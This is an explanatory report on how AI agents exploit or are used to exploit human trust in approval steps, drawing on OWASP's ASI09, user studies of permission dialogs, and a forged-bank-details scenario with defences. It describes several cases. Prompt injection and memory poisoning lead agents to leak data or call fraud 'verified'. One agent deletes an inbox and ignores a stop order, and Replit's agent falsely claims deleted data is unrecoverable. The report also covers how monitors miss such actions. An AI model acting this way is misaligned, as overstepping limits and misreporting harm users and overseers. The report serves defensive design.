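OWASP is a nonprofit community known for its lists of common software security risks. In December 2025, it published a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, drawing on more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). The ninth, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* defines it as abusing people's trust, and their deference to apparent authority, to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information. This definition applies whether or not the victim sees a mind in the agent.

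PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a page from a company that sells defences, gives examples such as invoice fraud through an AI assistant and explanations used to manipulate people. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) illustrates the category with two design failures: an agent that deletes files or sends bulk messages without asking anyone, and an agent that asks so often that people approve without reading. Adding approval prompts to fix the first failure can easily cause the second.

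In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the article that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that the ten risks are not theoretical and that polished explanations have already misled operators into approving harmful actions. But they name an incident for six of the risks and none for this one, ASI09. They list the case of Replit's agent deleting a database under rogue agents, although the agent's false claim that nobody could restore the data is arguably closer to ASI09.

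SecureFlag, which trains software developers in security, summarises measures against ASI09:

- Designers should keep persuasive and emotional language out of safety-critical steps.
- The interface should mark doubtful material with cues such as "unverified", and oversight should increase with the possible harm.
- A preview of an action must not change anything or contact another computer, since otherwise looking at the action could set it off.
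- Software should raise an alert when an agent skips a check or departs from its approved routine.
- Users should have an obvious way to report suspicious behaviour.

Researchers have tested some of these ideas on people, with mixed results.

### Plainer wording

Suppose an agent presents an invoice with the words "I've double-checked this for you and I'm happy with it!" A plainer version might read "Amount matches the order. Bank details changed since last payment." This removes the suggestion that a careful colleague is looking after the user. It also adds two facts, which probably help the user more than the change of tone does.

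In most experiments, tone alone did little to change how much people relied on a chatbot. Freire and colleagues suggest that verbs such as "says" lead people to imagine a speaker with intentions. They say this could strengthen anthropomorphism, but they don't present it as the cause.

Plain wording may be more useful for keeping users aware of the operator. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* argues that people's trust depends mostly on the AI itself when it seems to have a lot of agency, and more on its designers when it seems to have little. It compares this to a puppet whose strings become less noticeable as it becomes more animated. If this is right, a lively agent could distract users from asking what the company behind it wants.

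### The case for human-like design

The strongest argument for human-like design is that people already know how to hold a conversation. They can ask an agent to move a meeting without learning which menu contains the command. Speech also helps people who can't see a screen, can't use a mouse or find reading difficult. Babel and colleagues point out that human-like behaviour is hard to avoid completely, because people have to understand whatever a machine communicates.

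These benefits come mainly from ordinary language. An agent can answer a spoken question clearly without a human name, a life story or claims to have feelings, so a designer can remove those and keep the agent easy to use.

Some products may need more than clear language. Babel and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion while reminding people that it is only a machine. They propose four levels of human-like design:

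- At the lowest level, a system makes no claim to be human-like.
- At the next, it has human-like features but is open about being a machine. They recommend this for most applications.
- Above that, it implies that it has goals of its own. They would consider this for exercise coaches and children's learning tools, if there is a strong reason not to be explicit.
- At the highest, it claims feelings and a lasting self. They would allow this only in rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide.

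The levels are useful for deciding how much human-likeness a product needs, but they don't account for what the product can do. An attacker has little to gain from a cheerful reading tutor that can only display stories. The same personality is riskier in an agent that can spend a parent's money, because a child's affection for the tutor could influence a purchase.

A reasonable compromise is to let the conversation be friendly and make the approval dialog plain. This keeps most of the convenience, and the change of tone is only slightly abrupt. It doesn't protect someone who reveals secrets in the conversation itself, where there may be no dialog.

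### Visible sources and doubt

Showing sources and signs of uncertainty can help keep users from assuming that a fluent answer is a competent one. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing users an "Explainable Rationale" for what the agent is doing and a "Confidence Signal" for how certain it is. Both can mislead users if the agent writes them. Babel and colleagues cite an experiment in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Models also often sound sure when they are guessing.

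A source helps only if checking it takes less effort than redoing the work, so a link to the exact line of a purchase order helps where a list of 12 documents doesn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a new display of agents' work helped people find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

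Low confidence from a model is more informative than high confidence, so an interface could flag "no matching order found" but never display "98% certain". Impersonal wording like "no matching order found" also conveys uncertainty without making the system seem more human.

### What you see is what you sign

Security engineers have long held that what a person sees must match what they sign. If a computer shows one contract and applies the person's digital signature to another, the person hasn't consented to what was signed. Hardware wallets, small devices that approve cryptocurrency payments, have their own screens for this reason. If an infected computer displays a false recipient, the device still shows the real one.

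European rules apply a similar principle to online payments. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code that approves a payment must be tied to a particular amount and payee, and the payer must see both. If either changes, the code stops working.

Approval dialogs for agents often lack this protection. An agent can misdescribe its own action, either by mistake or because an attacker has influenced the agent.

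*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to agents that use a web browser. Just before the agent submits a form, separate software reads the real destination, recipient, amount and file from the form itself. It displays them in a part of the browser that neither the web page nor the agent can alter. If the person approves, the software checks that the action has not changed and then carries it out.

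Other kinds of action need different records. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging which tool an agent used, with what arguments, on what resource and under whose identity, and whether a person or the software approved it. An approval dialog could use the same information. The main difficulty is that someone has to write code that turns each kind of action into facts a user can understand.

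On a screen, a dialog can appear outside the agent's window, but someone who hears the agent and the dialog in the same synthetic voice can't tell which words came from the agent. A separate voice or device for approvals would help, and designers should test it with people who rely on speech.

### Do accurate facts lead to better decisions?

A dialog can be accurate and still omit what the user needs to spot a problem. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

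Hossain and colleagues tested four dialogs on 80 volunteers, 20 per dialog. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, six of which broke the user's rules. The simplest dialog briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

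| Dialog | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the stated consequence approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as those who saw only a short description. They also took twice as long, refused slightly more safe requests and reported a heavier workload (43 against 27 on a 100-point scale). It is less certain that stating the consequence works better than listing events. After adjustment, stating the consequence did 7.9 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either dialog.

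The researchers wrote the consequences for this test, but a real product would need software to find them. Their monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A reviewer would see nothing unusual about the violations it missed, and might be less suspicious of them because the dialog normally points out problems.

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. Someone who sees an unsafe request every minute or so has good reason to keep reading them carefully. At work, nearly every request may be harmless, which makes it much harder to stay attentive.

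### Extra confirmation for irreversible steps

Extra confirmation is meant to counter haste and the assumption that an agent will check before doing something drastic. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Dependable confirmation requires software that holds the action until the user answers, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask.

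*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. "Move 40 files to the bin, recoverable for 30 days" deserves less attention than "Delete 40 files permanently", though an agent might describe both as "cleaning up the folder".

Where undo works, it is often better than a prompt, because the user doesn't have to do anything unless something goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which the company's coding agent can edit files inside a project without a check, since the project normally keeps earlier versions. An extra prompt is most valuable for actions that can't be undone, such as paying a thief or sending a password to a stranger.

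*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do a task after a user denies permission. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal. A permission dialog could offer a separate answer for each case, such as "find another way" and "don't do this at all".

### How false alarms use up attention

To avoid asking about every action, a company can use software that flags only suspicious ones. When harmful actions are rare, such software works less well than its accuracy suggests.

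Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. An alert system that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 harmful actions and 4,995 harmless ones. Only 1.8% of its alerts would involve harmful actions.

The most informative dialog in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds to review. At that rate, reviewing every alert would take about 47 hours. A reviewer who approved everything without looking would approve all 90 harmful actions the software had caught, but would still be right 98.2% of the time, and would learn from experience that reading the alerts is a waste of time.

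Now suppose the company raises alerts only for high-stakes actions, such as permanent deletions and payments to new recipients. Assume there are 2,000 of these, including 80 of the 100 harmful actions. At the same accuracy, the software flags 72 harmful actions and 96 harmless ones. About 43% of the alerts are now real, and reviewing all 168 takes an hour and a half.

However, 28 harmful actions now pass without an alert, up from 10. The company accepts this because reviewers are much more likely to read 168 alerts than 5,085, and because the actions it has stopped checking should do less damage. Both assumptions could be wrong. An attacker who knows which actions trigger an alert will look for ones that don't, and harmless high-stakes actions may resemble harmful ones, which would raise the false-alarm rate.

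The improvement also depends on choosing categories that contain a large share of the harm. If only two of the 2,000 actions were harmful, the same rate as everywhere else, there would be fewer alerts, but still only 1.8% of them would be real.

A company could also reduce false alarms by improving the software. Anthropic's automated reviewer applies a quick filter, then examines more closely whatever the filter flags. In tests, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, while the filter alone missed 6.6%. In the example, the full system's rates would produce about 483 alerts, of which 83 (17%) would be correct. This calculation is rough because 52 cases are too few for a precise miss rate.

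Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the record before passing it to an automated reviewer, so that the reviewer judges "what the agent did, not what the agent said". In tests, the reviewer was less accurate when the record included those messages and the results from tools. The rule of basing approval on the action rather than the agent's description of it therefore seems useful for software reviewers as well as for people.

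### How often people approve

Anthropic first reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. The company thinks this suggests that many people approve prompts without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people are checking. In the example with 100,000 actions, a perfect reviewer who saw every action would approve 99.9% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from fatigue or pressure to finish. To find out whether people are checking, researchers have to include actions that people should refuse.

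In a study commissioned by Anthropic, a research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command during coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

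Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, which could account for some of the drop.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which supported its decision to make automated review the default in August 2026. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. The comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side blocked, so software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier 0.4% rate suggests Anthropic's reviewer doesn't block everything. Even if people at work blocked three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, they would still approve most of them.

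If the testers' rate applied to the 90 harmful actions flagged in the example, reviewers would stop about 12 of them. A company that counted alerts would conclude that it had caught 90% of the harmful actions, even though about 88 of the 100 had gone ahead.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking first, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the effect clear. For example, a prompt may accurately show the command to run a setup script but not what the script does. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky it is to turn prompts off.

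### Asking less often without losing the benefit

Calibrated friction is meant to solve this by prompting users only when their answer matters. Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, and others relied on automated review. The rest set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

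The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent writing the rules. People with rules also blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than people asked to approve every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

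The three systems differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. A prompt triggered by someone's own rule may feel like proof that the protection is working, much as alerts about a corrupted agent reassured some people. The experiment also doesn't rule out calibrated friction, because Yan's rules sorted actions by type rather than by how suspicious they were, and seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, far more than most people would meet in a normal day.

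People may pay more attention when asked to approve a plan than when asked to approve individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many probably reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous, but they do seem to be reading it. A plan describes a purpose in ordinary language, and it appears before the user has answered dozens of other prompts.

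Approving a plan can't replace later checks, because an attacker may influence the agent after the work begins. In the invoice example, the original plan to send the auditor summary totals was harmless. The software would have to compare the agent's recorded actions with the plan, which is close to SecureFlag's advice to detect departures from an approved routine. Agents revise their plans all the time, so an alert for every change would again show users too many prompts. It would be better to alert them only when a change also has a serious or permanent effect. The user would then see no alert if the agent checked the invoices in a different order, but would see one before the agent sent a file of raw data outside the company.

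## How should organisations deploy agents if some users will be fooled?

Even with the best dialog that Hossain and colleagues tested, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. An organisation that deploys agents should therefore expect its staff to approve some unsafe requests, and arrange its systems so that one bad approval does limited damage.

Attackers will fool some agents as well as some users. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports that an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fully prevented. The official advises developers to treat language models as "inherently confusable deputies" and limit the harm that corrupted output can do. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's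 behalf.

### A forged change of bank details

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to read invoices and prepare payments. A criminal breaks into the email account of the company's packaging supplier and sends an invoice for £48,000, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks. The agent finds that the account number in the note matches the one on the invoice. It then presents the payment to a clerk with the words "New bank details verified. Ready to pay." But the match doesn't show that the account belongs to the supplier, because the criminal wrote both documents.

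Criminals were emailing forged changes of bank details long before AI agents existed. Such an email needs no hidden instructions, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection wouldn't stop it. A clerk who opens the email might question the change, but a clerk who reads only an agent's summary describing the change as "verified" has less reason to.

An attacker could also corrupt the agent's checks directly. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a false entry in an agent's memory leads it to report that a supplier payment meets company policy. A finance worker then approves the fraudulent payment.

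### Narrow permissions and limits

An agent's permissions determine how much an attacker gains by hijacking it. On Moltbook, nobody could reliably tell who controlled an account, and many agents had access to their owners' email and files. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) warns that an attacker could inherit that access.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, addresses a similar danger in companies. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires.

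The manufacturer could let its agent draft payments but not edit supplier records or send money. If the payment software takes the account number from the supplier's record rather than the agent's draft, the £48,000 goes to the real supplier. These limits don't apply to the clerk, so the protection fails if the clerk can edit the record and copies in the new number because the agent's summary describes it as verified.

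The company could also split the work between agents. The agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A reader that handles strangers' emails but has no payment tools can't pay anyone, whatever instructions an email contains. But it could still pass the criminal's account number to the agent that makes payments as ordinary data.

Spending limits reduce the loss even when everyone believes the forgery, as long as the payment software enforces them and the agent can't change them. If the software pays no more than £10,000 to any account in the 30 days after someone adds it, the loss falls from £48,000 to £10,000. The limit has to apply to the total paid to the account, since the criminal could otherwise send five invoices for £9,600 each. The limit delays most of the payment to a supplier that really has changed banks, unless someone confirms the change before the 30 days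 are up.

Limiting the data an agent can read might prevent the next fraud, though it wouldn't stop this payment. An agent that can read every contract could leak which suppliers the company will pay next month and how much, and that information is very useful to a forger. An agent that can read only open invoices and the matching orders has less to leak.

### A second person

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. This helps much less than it seems to if both approvers rely on the agent's summary. In the study Anthropic commissioned, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If two reviewers each independently refused that share, about 75% of the commands would still go through. Colleagues are unlikely to act independently, because each may assume the other has checked.

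A second person is more useful if they look at different evidence. One employee could confirm that the packaging arrived, while another sees only the change to the supplier's record, without the word "verified", and has to find out why it happened.

Adding more agents has the same weakness, because a second agent that reads the same forged email may well reach the same conclusion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having redundant agents check each other's output and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, plus a person when the stakes are high. But Dykstra warns that two models with the same prompts, tools, data and incentives are redundant but not truly independent.

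Dykstra also describes how an approver can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for a decision without the evidence, time or authority to judge it. If the first clerk is in that position, adding a second clerk with the same summary and button only gives the company another person to blame.

### Confirmation through a separate channel

The best single defence in this example is a rule that nobody pays into a changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier on a number the company had before the request arrived. The criminal controls the supplier's email but not its phone, so the call reaches the real supplier, who denies changing banks, and the company keeps its money. The rule works even if the employee misses the forgery and trusts the agent, as long as they make the call.

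The six agencies recommend confirming critical parts of an agent's output against "multiple sources". That isn't strict enough for bank details, because the note and the invoice would count as two matching sources. At least one source has to be outside the attacker's control.

A phone call can still fail in several ways:

- The employee may use the number printed on the forged invoice, or ask the agent to find one.
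- The criminal may have sent a new phone number a month earlier. Changes to contact details therefore need a call to the old number too.
- A new supplier has no earlier number on file, so the company would have to get one from somewhere other than the invoice, such as a signed contract.
- The person who answers may confirm the change without checking, or may be part of the fraud.

### Reversible actions

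In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. The damage was small, but it would have been smaller if the booking system had had a way to restore people to the list.

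Bank transfers are hard to reverse once a criminal has moved the money on. The manufacturer could hold the first payment to a changed account for two working days and notify the supplier. The hold prevents the loss only if someone discovers the forgery before the payment is released. Without the notice, it would mostly delay the loss, because the supplier has little reason to complain until its payment is overdue. The criminal can delete an emailed notice from the supplier's inbox, so the manufacturer should send a text message or letter to contact details it already had.

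### Independent logs

The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Logs usually help after a loss. The manufacturer could use them to see when the criminal's account number arrived and whether any other payments had gone to it. But logs can also be misleading. In the procurement scenario, the records look legitimate because the attacker acts through a trusted agent.

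Logs can sometimes prevent a loss as well. The agencies suggest flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. Software could similarly test a claim of "verified" by holding the payment if the log has no record of a call to the supplier. The test has to be specific, because the manufacturer's agent did carry out a check, but one that couldn't reveal the forgery.

### A named operator

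Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that in August 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to give each agent a distinct identity, name who is responsible for its operation and make sure they can stop it immediately.

Naming an operator wouldn't prevent the first payment to the criminal, but it would give someone the authority to suspend the agent, contact the bank and look for other changed accounts when the supplier asks where its money is. If the finance and IT departments each think the other is in charge of the agent, the criminal has more time to repeat the trick.

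The operator should be someone who can change the agent's permissions and limits, such as the head of finance, not the clerk who approves payments. OpenAI says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, and that a valid credential doesn't authorise everything the agent might do with it. OpenAI has an interest in placing responsibility on its customers, but the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* also held the company that used the chatbot responsible.

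### What is binding and what is advice

Almost all official guidance on deploying agents is advisory. The six agencies describe the material in their document as general and not legal advice, and they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A manufacturer that followed this strictly would let the agent match invoices to orders but not make payments, because paying a £48,000 invoice is not low-risk. Formal guidance will replace the NCSC's provisional August advice.

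The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. The document uses the term "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

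The document also doesn't cover fraud well. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, which excludes cases where an agent obeys a fraudster's hidden instructions. The recommended practices for keeping evidence, shutting agents down and informing affected parties would still be useful in those cases.

NIST is developing more detailed US guidance by adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents as planned subjects, but so far it includes an outline only for predictive AI. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

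Even a government standard can leave organisations a lot of choice about oversight. The standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions only as something that oversight "may include".

The binding rules come mostly from laws written without agents in mind. A company that pays a criminal by mistake will usually still owe its supplier the money. European payment rules require the payer to see the amount and payee they are approving, but that wouldn't have protected the manufacturer, because the clerk would have seen the correct amount and the criminal's account and approved both. Companies can also make advice binding on each other, such as when an insurer writes the phone-call rule into a policy.

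### Dykstra's "accountable partial understanding"

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an organisation that can't understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions isn't ready to deploy it. No organisation is ready if this requires complete understanding. Dykstra assumes that understanding will always be partial, and asks how an organisation can keep attackers from exploiting what it doesn't know. Dykstra proposes "accountable partial understanding", which means stating explicitly what people know about a system, what evidence they have, who is responsible and what they can do if they turn out to be wrong.

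Dykstra describes four kinds of attack on understanding, and a single forged invoice could involve all of them:

- An attack on intent exploits a loosely worded goal. If a manager has told the agent to "keep supplier records up to date", a forged change looks like part of the job.
- An attack on evidence satisfies a check without making the conclusion true, as the matching account numbers did.
- An attack on delegation exploits the agent's authority, which is more valuable to the criminal if the agent can edit supplier records.
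- An attack on human comprehension exploits what reviewers see and when they see it. The criminal might send the invoice on the last afternoon of the month, when the clerk has 60 payments to approve.

Dykstra then sets six conditions for partial understanding to count as accountable. The table applies them to the invoice.

| Condition | What the manufacturer would need |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | A statement that the agent compared two documents and assumed the supplier sent both |
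| Inspectable evidence | The original email and both account numbers |
| Assigned responsibility | A named person who accepts or rejects changes to supplier records |
| Visible residual unknowns | A note that nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier |
| Actionability | The supplier's old phone number and the power to hold the payment |
| Temporal maintenance | A rule that cancels the approval if the supplier reports a break-in |

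The note about what remains unknown would probably help the clerk most. "Nobody has confirmed this change with the supplier" describes the same situation as "New bank details verified", but from the first message the clerk can see that the change still needs to be confirmed.

Five design principles turn these conditions into features of a system:

- Bounded delegation means that people decide in advance what an agent may do and on what evidence. Its authority should shrink when the evidence is thin.
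- Actions should produce evidence, and something independent of the agent should evaluate it.
- The system should record its assumptions and recognise when they no longer hold.
- Different people should see different information. The clerk needs to know that nobody has called the supplier, while an auditor needs the full history.
- People should still be able to intervene before an action becomes permanent, with a register showing what nobody has checked.

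Dykstra also proposes two things to measure. One is evidence linkage, meaning whether each claim behind an action leads back to evidence that someone can inspect, stated assumptions and a responsible person. The manufacturer's agent might claim that the price matches the order, the goods arrived, the supplier is an existing one and the bank details are correct. If only the first three have proper evidence, a simple count gives a fairly good score of 75%, even though the fraud lies in the bank details. A useful score would therefore have to give more weight to claims that could cause a large loss if they were false.

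Invalidation latency is how long a system takes to detect that something it relied on is no longer true. Suppose a supplier reports a break-in at 10:00 and the payment run starts at noon. The system saves the money if it suspends the supplier's recent changes by 10:20, but not if it updates its records overnight. Dykstra suggests that auditors test this by introducing changes, such as altered prompts or missing data, and watching how the system responds.

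The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results, and Dykstra acknowledges that its principles have precedents in established practices such as least privilege, independent review and change control. In the invoice example, most of the protection comes from an ordinary phone call. The framework could still help a company realise it needs the call, because nobody could produce proper evidence for "verified" without one.

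Dykstra suggests testing the proposal by first checking which of the desired properties existing agent systems already have. Researchers could then randomly assign finance teams to use their normal process, the same process with compulsory phone calls, or the full framework, and mix harmless forgeries with genuine changes of bank details. They would compare how much money each team would have lost, how many genuine payments it delayed and how much time it spent. If the full framework did no better than the phone calls, its extra records wouldn't be worth keeping for this task. The researchers should also let some attackers target the records, since Dykstra expects criminals to manipulate logs and overwhelm reviewers.

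### Training staff with simulated attacks

ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, recommended in August 2026 that organisations train staff for their particular roles, using AI-related scenarios from their daily work. The clerk, for example, could practise handling a forged change of bank details that an agent recommends.

The company can test such training by occasionally inserting a forged change, with the payment secretly blocked, and recording whether the clerk phones the supplier before approving it. This is similar to the use of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. It is a better test than asking staff whether they now feel more careful, because in the experiment with corrupted agents, confidence did not predict who noticed an attack.

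It is also better to teach staff to make the call than to spot forgeries. A forged invoice sent from the supplier's real email account may contain no visible mistakes, so a clerk trained to spot forgeries could read it carefully and still approve it. It is easy to observe whether someone made a phone call, and this doesn't depend on how good the forgery is.

To find out whether training works, a company would need to test trained and untrained staff some months after the training. It would also need to check that trained staff still approve genuine changes.

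Few companies could run this test alone. Suppose training doubled the share of staff who made the call, from 14% to 28%. With one simulated attack per person, researchers would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A professional body or a bank could instead combine results from many small finance teams.

A simulated attack can also show whether a small team follows the rule to call before approving a payment. If eight of its ten clerks approve the forged request without calling, changing the payment software so that nobody can release the money without recording a call would probably do more than sending them on another course.

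### Do these controls remove the benefit of delegation?

An agent can still be worth using if people have to check only a small share of its actions. Suppose the manufacturer receives 1,000 invoices a month and a clerk needs six minutes to process each one by hand, or 100 hours in total. If 20 invoices contain new bank details and each needs a ten-minute phone call to check, the calls take three hours and 20 minutes. The company still saves most of the clerk's time, provided the agent handles the other 980 invoices accurately.

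The calls are also cheap compared with the loss. If a call costs £5 in staff time and always reveals a forgery, and a successful forgery costs £48,000, calling saves money on average if more than one change in 9,600 is forged. If calls caught only half of the forgeries, the break-even point would be one in 4,800.

The objection is stronger when speed is the reason for using an agent. In one of Dykstra's examples, an agent defends a company's network, and waiting for a person could give an intruder time to spread. Dykstra would let the agent impose temporary containment immediately but require a person to confirm any lasting policy change. This keeps most of the speed, though a temporary block can still cut off legitimate users.

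For some tasks, checking an agent's actions may take as long as the work did before. If every payment goes to a new recipient, for example, each one needs its own confirmation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether to reduce or eliminate a low-value process before automating it.

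The agencies recommend giving an agent little autonomy at first and increasing it gradually. Before a company removes a check, it should test the agent with forged bank details, because six months of correct payments are little evidence of how the agent handles forgeries if none arrived in that time.
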